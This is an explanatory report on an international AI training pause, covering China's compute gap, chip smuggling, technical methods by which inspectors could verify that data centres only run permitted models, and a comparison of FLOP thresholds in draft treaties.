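Even with smuggling, China has far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, and Epoch AI has studied it in satellite images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world. They inferred which chips it contained from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time, and estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were in operation. Together, these chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence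 interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Each 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 has two and a half times the performance of an H100.

Only two of the other Chinese sites reviewed in depth were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

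Restrictions on chipmaking are a large part of why Huawei trails Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) argues that export controls limit the improvements that matter most to Huawei's growth. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, giving it about 100 times as much computing power in total. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

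The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips in 2026. A B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so that is at most 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure of 880,000. On either estimate, Huawei's output is only a few per cent of American chip designers'.

Licensed sales could add to China's computing power faster than smuggling has. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. An H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so these sales would provide more than four times Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

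### Slower training or more efficient training?

Supporters say the controls have slowed Chinese AI development by making chips scarce. Critics say scarcity has led Chinese developers to get more out of fewer chips and has given Huawei a protected market at home. There is evidence for both views.

China does have a shortage of AI chips. According to the Hudson Institute, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have spoken publicly about limited access to compute. Shilov reported in September 2026 that Huawei had put off foreign sales of its AI chips because it couldn't meet demand at home (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

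Export controls are only part of the cause. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably buy fewer chips than the US companies even without the controls. China's priorities may also differ. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence.

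Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than the gap in compute would suggest. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but that its leading labs are only six to nine months ahead. Sales of AI computing power have been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and at that rate a sevenfold increase takes about two years. If capability depended only on the amount of hardware, Chinese models should be about two years behind.

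Efficiency explains some of the difference. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Chinese labs have been catching up with less compute. US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models, but analysts say this isn't the only explanation. Chinese labs can also rent chips abroad. None of this shows that the controls made Chinese labs more efficient. American companies look for savings too, since a method that halves the cost of training is worth more to a company with more chips.

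China's move to domestic chips also has more than one cause. IFP argues that allowing more American chips into China would do little to slow this move, because Huawei cannot meet demand and the government can require firms to buy Chinese chips. China restricted the H20 just after the United States allowed its sale again, which supports this view.

So far, Chinese chips have made more progress in running models than in training them. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models but are only beginning to be used for training.

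Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Developers can still train on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost.

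The controls have probably greatly reduced the compute available in China, but have reduced the capability of Chinese models much less. A pause that only limited hardware could have the same weakness, because developers would still have a strong incentive to look for better methods.

### What carries over to a pause

The record suggests that governments can limit chip production more reliably than the movement of finished chips. Smugglers need only a front company and a shipping route to move a chip. China has spent years trying to replace the factories and machines it can't buy, but Huawei still makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. The restrictions on machines have gaps too, as some Chinese factories have kept restricted equipment running. A pause that stopped new chip production could still be enforced more reliably than one that relied on tracing chips already sold.

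How much smuggling a government can tolerate depends on its goal. The United States wants to stay ahead, so it can accept losing 3% of the world's compute to smugglers. A pause, however, is meant to stop certain training runs altogether, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is comparable to all the compute that xAI, a leading American lab, had at the end of 2025.

Smuggling might be harder under a treaty. Chinese police have no reason to pursue people who sell restricted chips, because the sales are legal in China. If China had agreed to a pause, its police and customs officers could investigate sellers, and the two governments could compare trade records like those that revealed the gap with Malaysia. Buyers would also have less use for an illicit chip if they couldn't openly sell the model they trained on it. But a government that wanted to cheat could protect its own smugglers.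 The export controls also don't show how well inspections of a rival's data centres would work, because they don't require China to let anyone in.

The controls also don't show whether the United States would restrain its own companies. American developers bought more chips every year while the controls were in force, and total sales kept growing. A pause would have to stop work at some of the country's most valuable companies. The government has loosened its chip rules several times since 2025, even though they apply mainly to a rival.

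Location checks designed to catch chip smugglers could be used almost unchanged to verify a pause, since they would also give inspectors a register of where chips are. But the United States can impose them only on chips that American companies design. If export controls push China towards Huawei, more of China's compute will come from chips that Washington cannot track. IFP recommends tightening controls on chips and chipmaking machines, tracking where American chips are sold, and preparing verification measures jointly with China. These aims could conflict, because if the United States proposes a pause while restricting China's access to chips, China may see the pause as a way to make the American lead permanent.

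China is drafting its own controls. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies in October, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreign customers could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Like the American controls, these rules restrict what foreigners can obtain, but they don't stop a Chinese company from training a larger model at home.

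## How could inspectors tell that a known data centre is not training a model?

Most AI chips can both train models and run them for customers, so inspectors can find a data centre without knowing what its chips are doing. To enforce a pause on training, they must either shut the chips down or gather evidence about what they compute.

### Switching the chips off

Inspectors could use existing tools to shut a site down and check that it stays off. They would read the power meter, walk through the building, seal the electrical supply to the racks and return unannounced. No other check gives stronger proof, because a chip without power can't train anything. The operator also reveals very little, because inspectors don't need to see any code, weights or customer data.

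*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably have to rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm that data centres were off, because the tools for finer checks aren't ready. It is a survey by a blogger who does not claim to be an expert.

Shutting down a data centre to stop training would also stop everything else it does. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3, idling the 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 would waste about $53 million worth of computing a day. Customers would also lose models they already use, which the open letter of 2023 did not call for withdrawing. Inspectors could instead switch off part of a site, but they would still need to know what the rest was doing. Better inspection tools would let data centres restart during a pause, and David (in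 Somerville) argues that this would make a treaty less costly and so more likely.

### What inspectors would check instead

Inference-only verification is a set of checks that known chips are only running permitted models, not training new ones. The checks rely on differences between running a model and training one. Training a large model across many racks requires moving enormous updates between them repeatedly for weeks. A rack that answers questions receives and sends text, and anyone with the same model and code can repeat the calculation later.

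Researchers have proposed six main methods. Each leaves gaps, so inspectors would combine several.

| Method | What it can show | What secrets it exposes | Cost to the operator | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the fast network between racks | Racks can't exchange updates at full speed | The layout of the network | Changes to software; some models run less efficiently | Possible now, untested at scale |
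| Capping data rates | Too little data moves between racks for ordinary large-scale training | The volume and timing of traffic | Low | Small prototypes |
| Recording traffic and recomputing a sample | Permitted models produced the recorded outputs | Sampled prompts, answers, code and weights, inside a sealed room | Around 1% more compute or less, plus the equipment | Prototypes of some parts |
| Wiping memory | A rack has kept nothing from earlier work | Almost none | About a day per rack in the first test | Too slow so far |
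| Accounting for all computation | Little capacity was left for undeclared work | Schedules and sizes of jobs | Record-keeping, possibly some wasted computation | Mostly theory |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A particular model produced a particular output | Almost none | 70 to 95 times the compute, for each output proved | A working prototype |

### Cutting and capping the network

A rack holds dozens of chips joined by very fast links. In a typical AI data centre, two networks connect the racks. The faster one, the backend network, carries the updates that keep copies of a model synchronised during training. The frontend network carries prompts and answers, and occasionally a whole model when the operator loads it.

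Inspectors would first have the operator remove the backend network. They could see that its cables and switches were gone without learning anything about the models. Some systems pass large working files between racks while they generate an answer, so the operator would need to rearrange its software to keep each conversation inside one rack.

The frontend network would still be fast enough for training, so inspectors would also cap its data rate. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a connection to the outside that can carry text but not training updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, an update at one byte per parameter is a trillion bytes:

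at 4 TB/s: 10¹² bytes ÷ (4 × 10¹² bytes per second) = 0.25 seconds

at 10 MB/s: 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

The higher rate is roughly what a backend network might carry for one rack, and the lower one is a possible cap. If the racks would normally exchange an update every ten seconds, waiting 28 hours for each update would make training about 10,000 times slower.

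In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) proposed limiting traffic between servers to 1 megabyte a second, and tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. When they trained language models across both servers, 2 to 3 gigabytes a second passed between them. Answering text questions produced about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images came closest to the limit, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second. Generating short videos produced less traffic than images, because the chips spent longer computing each one.

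They also tried a published training method that exchanges updates only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still flagged the run because each exchange reached 150 to 200 megabytes a second. The monitor only recorded these exchanges, whereas a strict cap would have slowed them.

In the example above, a training method that cut traffic a hundredfold would reduce the slowdown from 10,000 times to 100 times, and a thousandfold cut would reduce it to 10 times. Such methods have mostly been tried on models far smaller than the leading ones, so nobody knows how well they would work on the leading ones. Reinforcement learning also needs less traffic between servers than pre-training does, so data-rate caps alone may not stop it.

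A cap also does not prevent training inside a single rack. A rack of 72 chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100, would take about seven and a half months to repeat the pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. That is much too slow for a leading model but fast enough for a small one. An operator with a thousand racks could train a thousand small models at once.

The cap's main advantages are that it would take little work to install and would protect the operator's privacy. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a company's engineers could install simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks. Inspectors would see how much data moved, but the operator could encrypt the contents. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the cap, so inspectors would have to allow occasional bursts or check each model on a separate server before letting it in.

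The prototype also ran as software on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily have made it report false figures. Separately, the verification company Amodo built a limiter into the network processors of individual server trays. Neither test shows how a cap would perform in a working data centre with thousands of chips and an owner trying to defeat it.

How strict the cap needs to be depends partly on how many chips inspectors have failed to find. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates suggest that this could be about 5% of the world's leading AI chips. If a rival had hidden them all, slowing training on the known chips twentyfold would leave the known and hidden chips with about the same training capacity. Slowing the known chips a thousandfold would add little protection until inspectors found more of the hidden ones.

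### Recording traffic and recomputing a sample

A cap limits how much data leaves a rack, but inspectors still don't know what the data is. They could learn more from a network tap, a device that copies or records the traffic on a cable. But that traffic includes customers' conversations and might include company secrets, so the operator won't let a rival's inspectors read it directly.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) specifies taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The taps would record only a hash of the data, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the data changes. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from its hash, and the operator would keep the original.

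Later, the inspectors would pick some of the hashes at random and ask the operator for the data behind them. The operator would send the data to a sealed room, where a computer would first check it against the recorded hashes. If the operator had altered or deleted anything, the hashes would not match.

The computer would then run the permitted model on the same prompt and check that it produced the same answer. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a version in which the computer could also check whether the treaty allowed the request. Only a signed message that the exchange had passed would leave the room. The operator can accept such a thorough check because it covers only a small fraction of the traffic and the room is secure.

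Random checks work well because cheating on a useful scale takes many forbidden outputs. Suppose that inspectors recompute one output in every 1,000, and the operator sends out 5,000 outputs that no permitted model produced. The chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, or about 99%

With 1,000 forbidden outputs, the chance would be 63%. Even 5,000 outputs of 1,000 tokens each, at two bytes per token, would hold only 10 megabytes, a hundred-thousandth of the trillion-byte update in the earlier example. An operator trying to pass training updates off as ordinary answers would almost certainly fail a check long before sending a complete update.

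The calculation assumes that the operator can't predict which outputs the inspectors will choose, or change the records afterwards. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes sampling from records that the operator has already committed to. Its design would also tie each computation to the hardware that performed it and the time it ran.

Recomputing one output in 1,000 would add about 0.1% to the compute bill, or 1% if the checking computers were ten times less efficient than the operator's. The taps and the secure room would cost extra. Chips round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Even if the operator is honest, the recomputed numbers may therefore differ from the originals in their last digits, which occasionally changes a word in the output.

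If inspectors tolerated rounding differences when they reran a data centre's work, an operator could hide things in those differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that inspectors can reproduce the rounding exactly if they know enough about how the original software ran. This worked with two widely used inference programs without slower settings. The checking computer did not need the same chip as the original, because software could imitate the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips.

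Some mismatches will still have innocent causes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives the examples of a stray cosmic ray and a bug in the inspectors' own software. A state that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction has less reason to fear getting caught, but treating every mismatch as a violation could wreck the treaty over a software bug. An agreement would therefore need to specify how many unexplained mismatches trigger a further search.

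Successful recomputation shows only that a certain program turned a certain input into a certain output, and a training step can pass that test too. Inspectors therefore need a list of permitted models and inference programs, which MIRI's design can enforce. They could also limit how much data goes into each calculation. A training step that started from updated weights would need a copy of those weights as an input. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, that copy takes up 2 terabytes, while a prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes.

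### Where to put the taps, and what they could leak

Cankaya argues that operators could add network taps to any existing AI data centre, an advantage over checks that need new chips (*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*). Taps at the building's edge have the least traffic to handle, but they can't capture traffic between racks. Extra taps on the internal network could capture the data that chips exchange as they compute.

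*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers tapping each chip's connections to its memory. That would give inspectors the most detailed view, but these connections carry terabytes a second and would be very hard to modify. Tapping the connections between servers would be more practical, because they carry around 100 gigabytes a second and follow more open designs, but inspectors would miss any data that stayed inside a server.

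A leak from the sealed room could reveal more than a leak from any other part of the system, because the computer inside handles weights, code and private conversations. If engineers limited secret leaks from the room to one kilobit a second, leaking a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a 10-kilobyte description of a new training algorithm would take 80 seconds. Companies may therefore worry more about leaks of their methods than of their weights. MIRI proposes cutting the room off from outside networks, monitoring it physically and repeating each calculation on several kinds of computer, so that neither side has to trust a single machine.

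Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026 built prototypes with physical taps. The hashing design covers only the first part of verification, and only for traffic that serves language models to outside customers. Other systems would have to do the recomputation, judge what is permitted and search for hidden transmitters. Taps can record only the traffic on the cables they are attached to, so inspectors would still have to examine the building.

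### Wiping memory

Even with capped data rates, a rack could build up forbidden results over weeks and send them out slowly. Inspectors could prevent this by wiping its memory at intervals and reloading only permitted models. They would need proof that the wipe had worked, because the operator owns the machine.

One way to prove that a machine has kept none of its old data is to fill its memory with new data, then demand pieces from random locations within a short time limit. A machine that had kept some of its old data wouldn't have had room for all the new data and couldn't return the requested pieces in time. The inspectors would learn only that the memory was full of the data they had asked for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that network taps could perform a similar check if they could also upload data to the cluster.

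Regularly wiping the racks makes a data-rate cap much stronger. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack can receive at most 864 gigabytes in a day, which is less than one full update for a trillion-parameter model. If inspectors wiped the rack every hour, it could receive only 36 gigabytes between wipes. Each rack would return to the permitted model after every wipe, so the many small changes that make up a training run could not accumulate.

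In Amodo's first test, however, proving that a rack was clean took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped. A rack that worked for a day and then spent a day under inspection would lose half its capacity. Storage drives cause most of the difficulty because they are slow to fill and contain spare space that ordinary software can't reach. Moving the drives out of the rack might cut the time to under an hour, but someone would have to check whatever the rack read from them.

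### Accounting for all computation

Inspectors could also account for the chips' whole capacity, because checking every output would not show whether the chips had done other work in between. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre keep a register of what its chips do. Inspectors would verify the entries, partly by rerunning some of the jobs, then calculate whether the chip-hours left unaccounted for were enough for a violation.

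The records must leave very little of the chips' time unexplained. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, records that accounted for 98% of the chips' time would leave 2,000 chip-days unexplained every day. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 40,700 chip-days, so three weeks of unexplained time would be enough to repeat it.

Inspectors can also learn little from a register of hours about how hard the chips worked. A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and typically leaves more than half of its arithmetic capacity unused. The operator could fill that capacity with harmless calculations, leaving no room for anything else, but this would use more electricity and might slow the text generation.

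*Notes on software based compute usage verification* examines whether owners could prove cryptographically that their chips do little besides a permitted calculation. If they could, a pause might need less political will, because rivals would not have to shut down their chips or hand them over. But the author doubts the problem is worth much effort and proposes a simpler arrangement. For now, accounting for compute use is better suited to exposing large discrepancies than to proving that chips did nothing else.

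### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An operator would first publish a short code, called a commitment, that commits it to a particular set of model weights without disclosing them. For any answer the model gives, the operator could then prove that those weights produced it. Inspectors could check the proof without a sealed room or a copy of the model, although most such systems still reveal the model's general design.

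Until recently, these proofs took far too much computation for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the cryptography company StarkWare. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

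A single H100 could produce proofs for about 110 tokens a second. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes, but the operator has to do this only once for roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 seconds. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much computation per chip as running the model normally, and 94 times in the comparison with the heaviest load.

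Proving every answer would take too much compute to be practical, but inspectors could demand proofs for a random sample. If they checked one answer in 1,000, the operator would need 7% to 9% more compute. If they checked one in 10,000, it would need less than 1% more. At the lower rate, a cheat could send out 50,000 forbidden answers before the chance of detection reached 99%, but at 1,000 tokens each, these would carry only about 100 megabytes.

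Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could be one tool for checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. But a proof shows only where one answer came from. Inspectors would still need taps to know that they had a record of all the answers, and some form of accounting to rule out other work on the same chips.

The software is also new. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to show that its slower verifier accepts only the statements it should. According to Pogorelec, people still have to confirm by hand that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee, and a mistake in it could reveal information the proof is supposed to hide. MIRI treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative second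 choice, to adopt if they mature enough to replace recomputation in a sealed room.

### Checks built into the chips

Manufacturers could instead build verification into the hardware. Many chips already have a protected area that can sign a statement about the code they are running. But researchers have repeatedly broken such protections. Inspectors from a rival state, such as China, would also have to believe that Nvidia had not given an American operator the keys for signing false statements.

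A more ambitious proposal, FlexHEG, puts the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, whose design both sides can inspect. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the device could compare the chip's memory with the job its owner had declared. It would have access to far more information than a tap on a cable, but would need to reveal only whether the two matched. Someone would still have to design it, test it against determined attackers and fit it to millions of chips, and there has been little public progress since the original proposal.

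Chips also record their own temperature, power use and memory traffic, and researchers have built software to recognise training from these readings. Inspectors could use it as a cheap early warning of training at a site whose owner is cooperating. An uncooperative owner could falsify the readings, and even independent sensors measure only side effects of the work, which the owner can alter to some extent.

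### Verifying training that the rules allow

All these checks suit a pause that forbids all training at the monitored sites. If an agreement allowed smaller training runs, or certain kinds, inspectors would need to confirm what a run did and how large it was.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for this in 2023, which Scher and Thiergart draw on. During training, each chip would occasionally record a hash of the weights held in its memory. The developer would keep the training data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages). Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their hashes and ask the developer to show which declared training run each hash came from.

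Inspectors would then take two neighbouring checkpoints and repeat the training between them in a data centre that both sides trusted. If the declared data and code turned the first checkpoint into the second, that would support the developer's account of that stretch. If the Olmo 3 run were divided into 1,000 stretches, repeating ten of them would take about 400 chip-days, or 1% of the original computation.

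Checking chips at random can reveal a large secret training run, because such a run occupies many chips for a long time. If the run used 5% of a site's chips and inspectors read the records of 100 randomly chosen chips, they would have a 99.4% chance of picking at least one chip used in the run. This works only if every chip's records are accurate, which requires secure hardware or firmware that today's data centres generally lack.

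Repeating part of a training run exposes much more information than repeating an answer. The trusted data centre would need the training data, the training algorithm and a full checkpoint, which is terabytes in size for a large model. Tiny rounding differences can also build up from one training step to the next, so the inspectors would have to reproduce the original arithmetic exactly or agree on how much error to allow.

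Training across several data centres is also harder to inspect, because large amounts of unreadable data would legitimately leave each building. In a discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one reader suggested that inspectors could monitor all the sites and check that the hash of data leaving one site matches the hash of data arriving at another. This data could then travel between approved sites but not to a hidden one.

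*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and the layers failed independently, at least one would detect it 98% of the time. A state that controlled both the building and its staff might defeat several layers in the same way, which would lower that figure.

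### How ready the tools are

Official and expert assessments differ, partly because they assume different opponents. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify today or in the near future. Amodo, which builds verification tools and so has an interest in the answer, also considers such rules verifiable. One example in its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* is a claim that certain compute is used only for inference.

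*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI at the inference stage. Fifteen already have some basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself, and the favourable ratings held only when the operator cooperated. A government could therefore use some of these tools to supervise domestic companies well before two rival states could rely on them.

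New data centres may be easier to secure than old ones. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. RAND designed them to protect weights and data from theft, and believes engineers could build them now with proven technology. Their fixed software and limited connections would also make training harder to hide. The same restrictions make them unsuitable for most commercial work, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

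The field is still small. In May 2026, just over 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. Most tests so far involve one method on a few machines, but inspectors need a combination of methods that works while a well-funded opponent tries to break it.

### Whether to start with inference

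Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into checks that allow only inference. Lui sees growing interest in putting these checks first, as in the AI 2040 plan, which would begin with inference-only verification and add verified training later. Lui doesn't consider inference checks useless or want research on them to stop, and isn't calling for an all-out effort on training verification either.

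The order in which the two kinds of check are developed matters because they support different agreements. Inference-only verification could support a global halt to training. Verifying training is arguably harder, as Lui acknowledges, but it would let some training continue, for example below an agreed number of FLOP. If only the first kind were ready when governments began to negotiate, they would have to either stop all training at monitored sites or allow some that they could not properly check.

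Supporters of starting with inference can answer that a partial tool is better than none, and that much of the equipment, such as taps, hashes and sealed rooms, would also help inspectors check training runs. Until training checks were ready, governments could confine approved training to a few closely inspected sites and examine each new model before anyone used it. This would allow exceptions to the pause, but only for as many runs as inspectors could supervise in person.

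## Where do treaty proposals draw the line, and how long would it hold?

Most draft AI treaties set a compute threshold and forbid only the training runs above it, because a small model, such as one a hospital trains to read scans, poses little danger. The drafts all set their limits in FLOP, but those limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

### The main drafts

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the lowest limit and would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. States would have 120 days to bring every cluster above the registration limit of 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility.

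*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips, a worldwide register of hardware, checks on buyers and quotas on chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten list its ban threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP, but the paper mentions that figure only as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and concentrates on how to enforce a limit.

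*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Below that level, the plan would require developers to have a licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments encourage AI tools but prevent autonomous, general-purpose systems that are smarter than people. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on all the compute that goes into a model's output, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by dividing the work into several runs. The chapter also proposes limiting the speed at which a finished model runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

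AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario rather than a treaty text. In its recommended future, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, all countries would first declare their compute and temporarily pause all new training runs. Companies would later resume and expand training slowly, and all their research would be public.

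| Draft | Training runs it bans | Lighter rules | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP; registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Use of existing models, small runs, exceptions such as medical AI and self-driving cars |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Tracking of chips, checks on buyers | Training below the ceiling |
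| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Licences above 10²⁵ FLOP | Smaller runs, and larger ones with a licence |
| Aguirre | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Reports above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | Most current AI, with heavy legal liability for the riskiest systems |
| AI Futures Project | All new runs, temporarily | Declared compute, public research | Use of existing models, then slow growth in training |

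### Why the drafts count FLOP

Ideally, a treaty would forbid dangerous abilities rather than large computations, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and MIRI argues that this may be too late. Companies can use small runs to forecast how well a large model will predict text, but that score is a poor guide to abilities such as automating AI research. The forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. By contrast, a developer can calculate a run's FLOP before starting it, and an inspector can check the calculation.

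Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities find only the dangers someone has thought to test for. They also considered measures based on memory speed and the connections between chips, which affect how much useful work a cluster can do, but found them too complicated and variable to be a clear trigger.

Training compute, measured in FLOP, is only a proxy for danger, and nobody knows how much of it is needed to train a dangerous system. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard. It therefore sets its limit well below the compute used to train leading models, although it doesn't consider those models dangerous enough by themselves to justify a halt.

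### What each limit would stop

MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid training runs that many organisations can afford. MIRI estimates that a run of this size costs around a million dollars. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over the limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025.

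In 2025, Aguirre proposed banning training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a figure chosen because no run had yet reached it, so the ban would have stopped nobody at first. It was meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent other powerful and disruptive systems. Licensing and liability would have to deal with those.

Earlier proposals also varied widely. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure MIRI later chose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other proposed thresholds, from 10²¹ FLOP to the 10²⁵ that the campaign group PauseAI favours.

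Existing laws set higher thresholds than MIRI proposes, and they impose duties on models above those thresholds rather than banning them. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. A reader of MIRI's explanation pointed this out and expected regulators to object to a ban on models that they don't yet count as frontier models. MIRI agreed that political feasibility had probably shaped the legal thresholds more than safety analysis had.

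### What a hidden site could do

The choice of limit also determines how small a secret project inspectors have to find. Take a hidden site of 10,000 H100s, the low end of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, and suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP per day

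The table shows how long this site would take to reach each limit and how many H100s, each drawing about one kilowatt, would be needed to reach it in a year.

| Limit | Time for 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power draw of that site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 3 days | About 80 | 0.08 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 29 days | About 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 8 years | About 79,000 | 79 MW |

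Only a training run that reaches the 10²⁷ limit needs a site larger than about 10 megawatts, the size at which satellites have a good chance of finding it. A developer willing to wait two or three years could use an even smaller site.

However, a low limit leaves more room for error. A project that secretly trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break MIRI's rule, but the model would be weaker than the leading ones already in use. The project would have to go far beyond the limit to threaten the treaty's purpose, which would take more chips or more time. A project that broke a 10²⁷ limit would have used more training compute than any model that existed when Aguirre proposed that limit.

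### The 16-chip rule and scattered training

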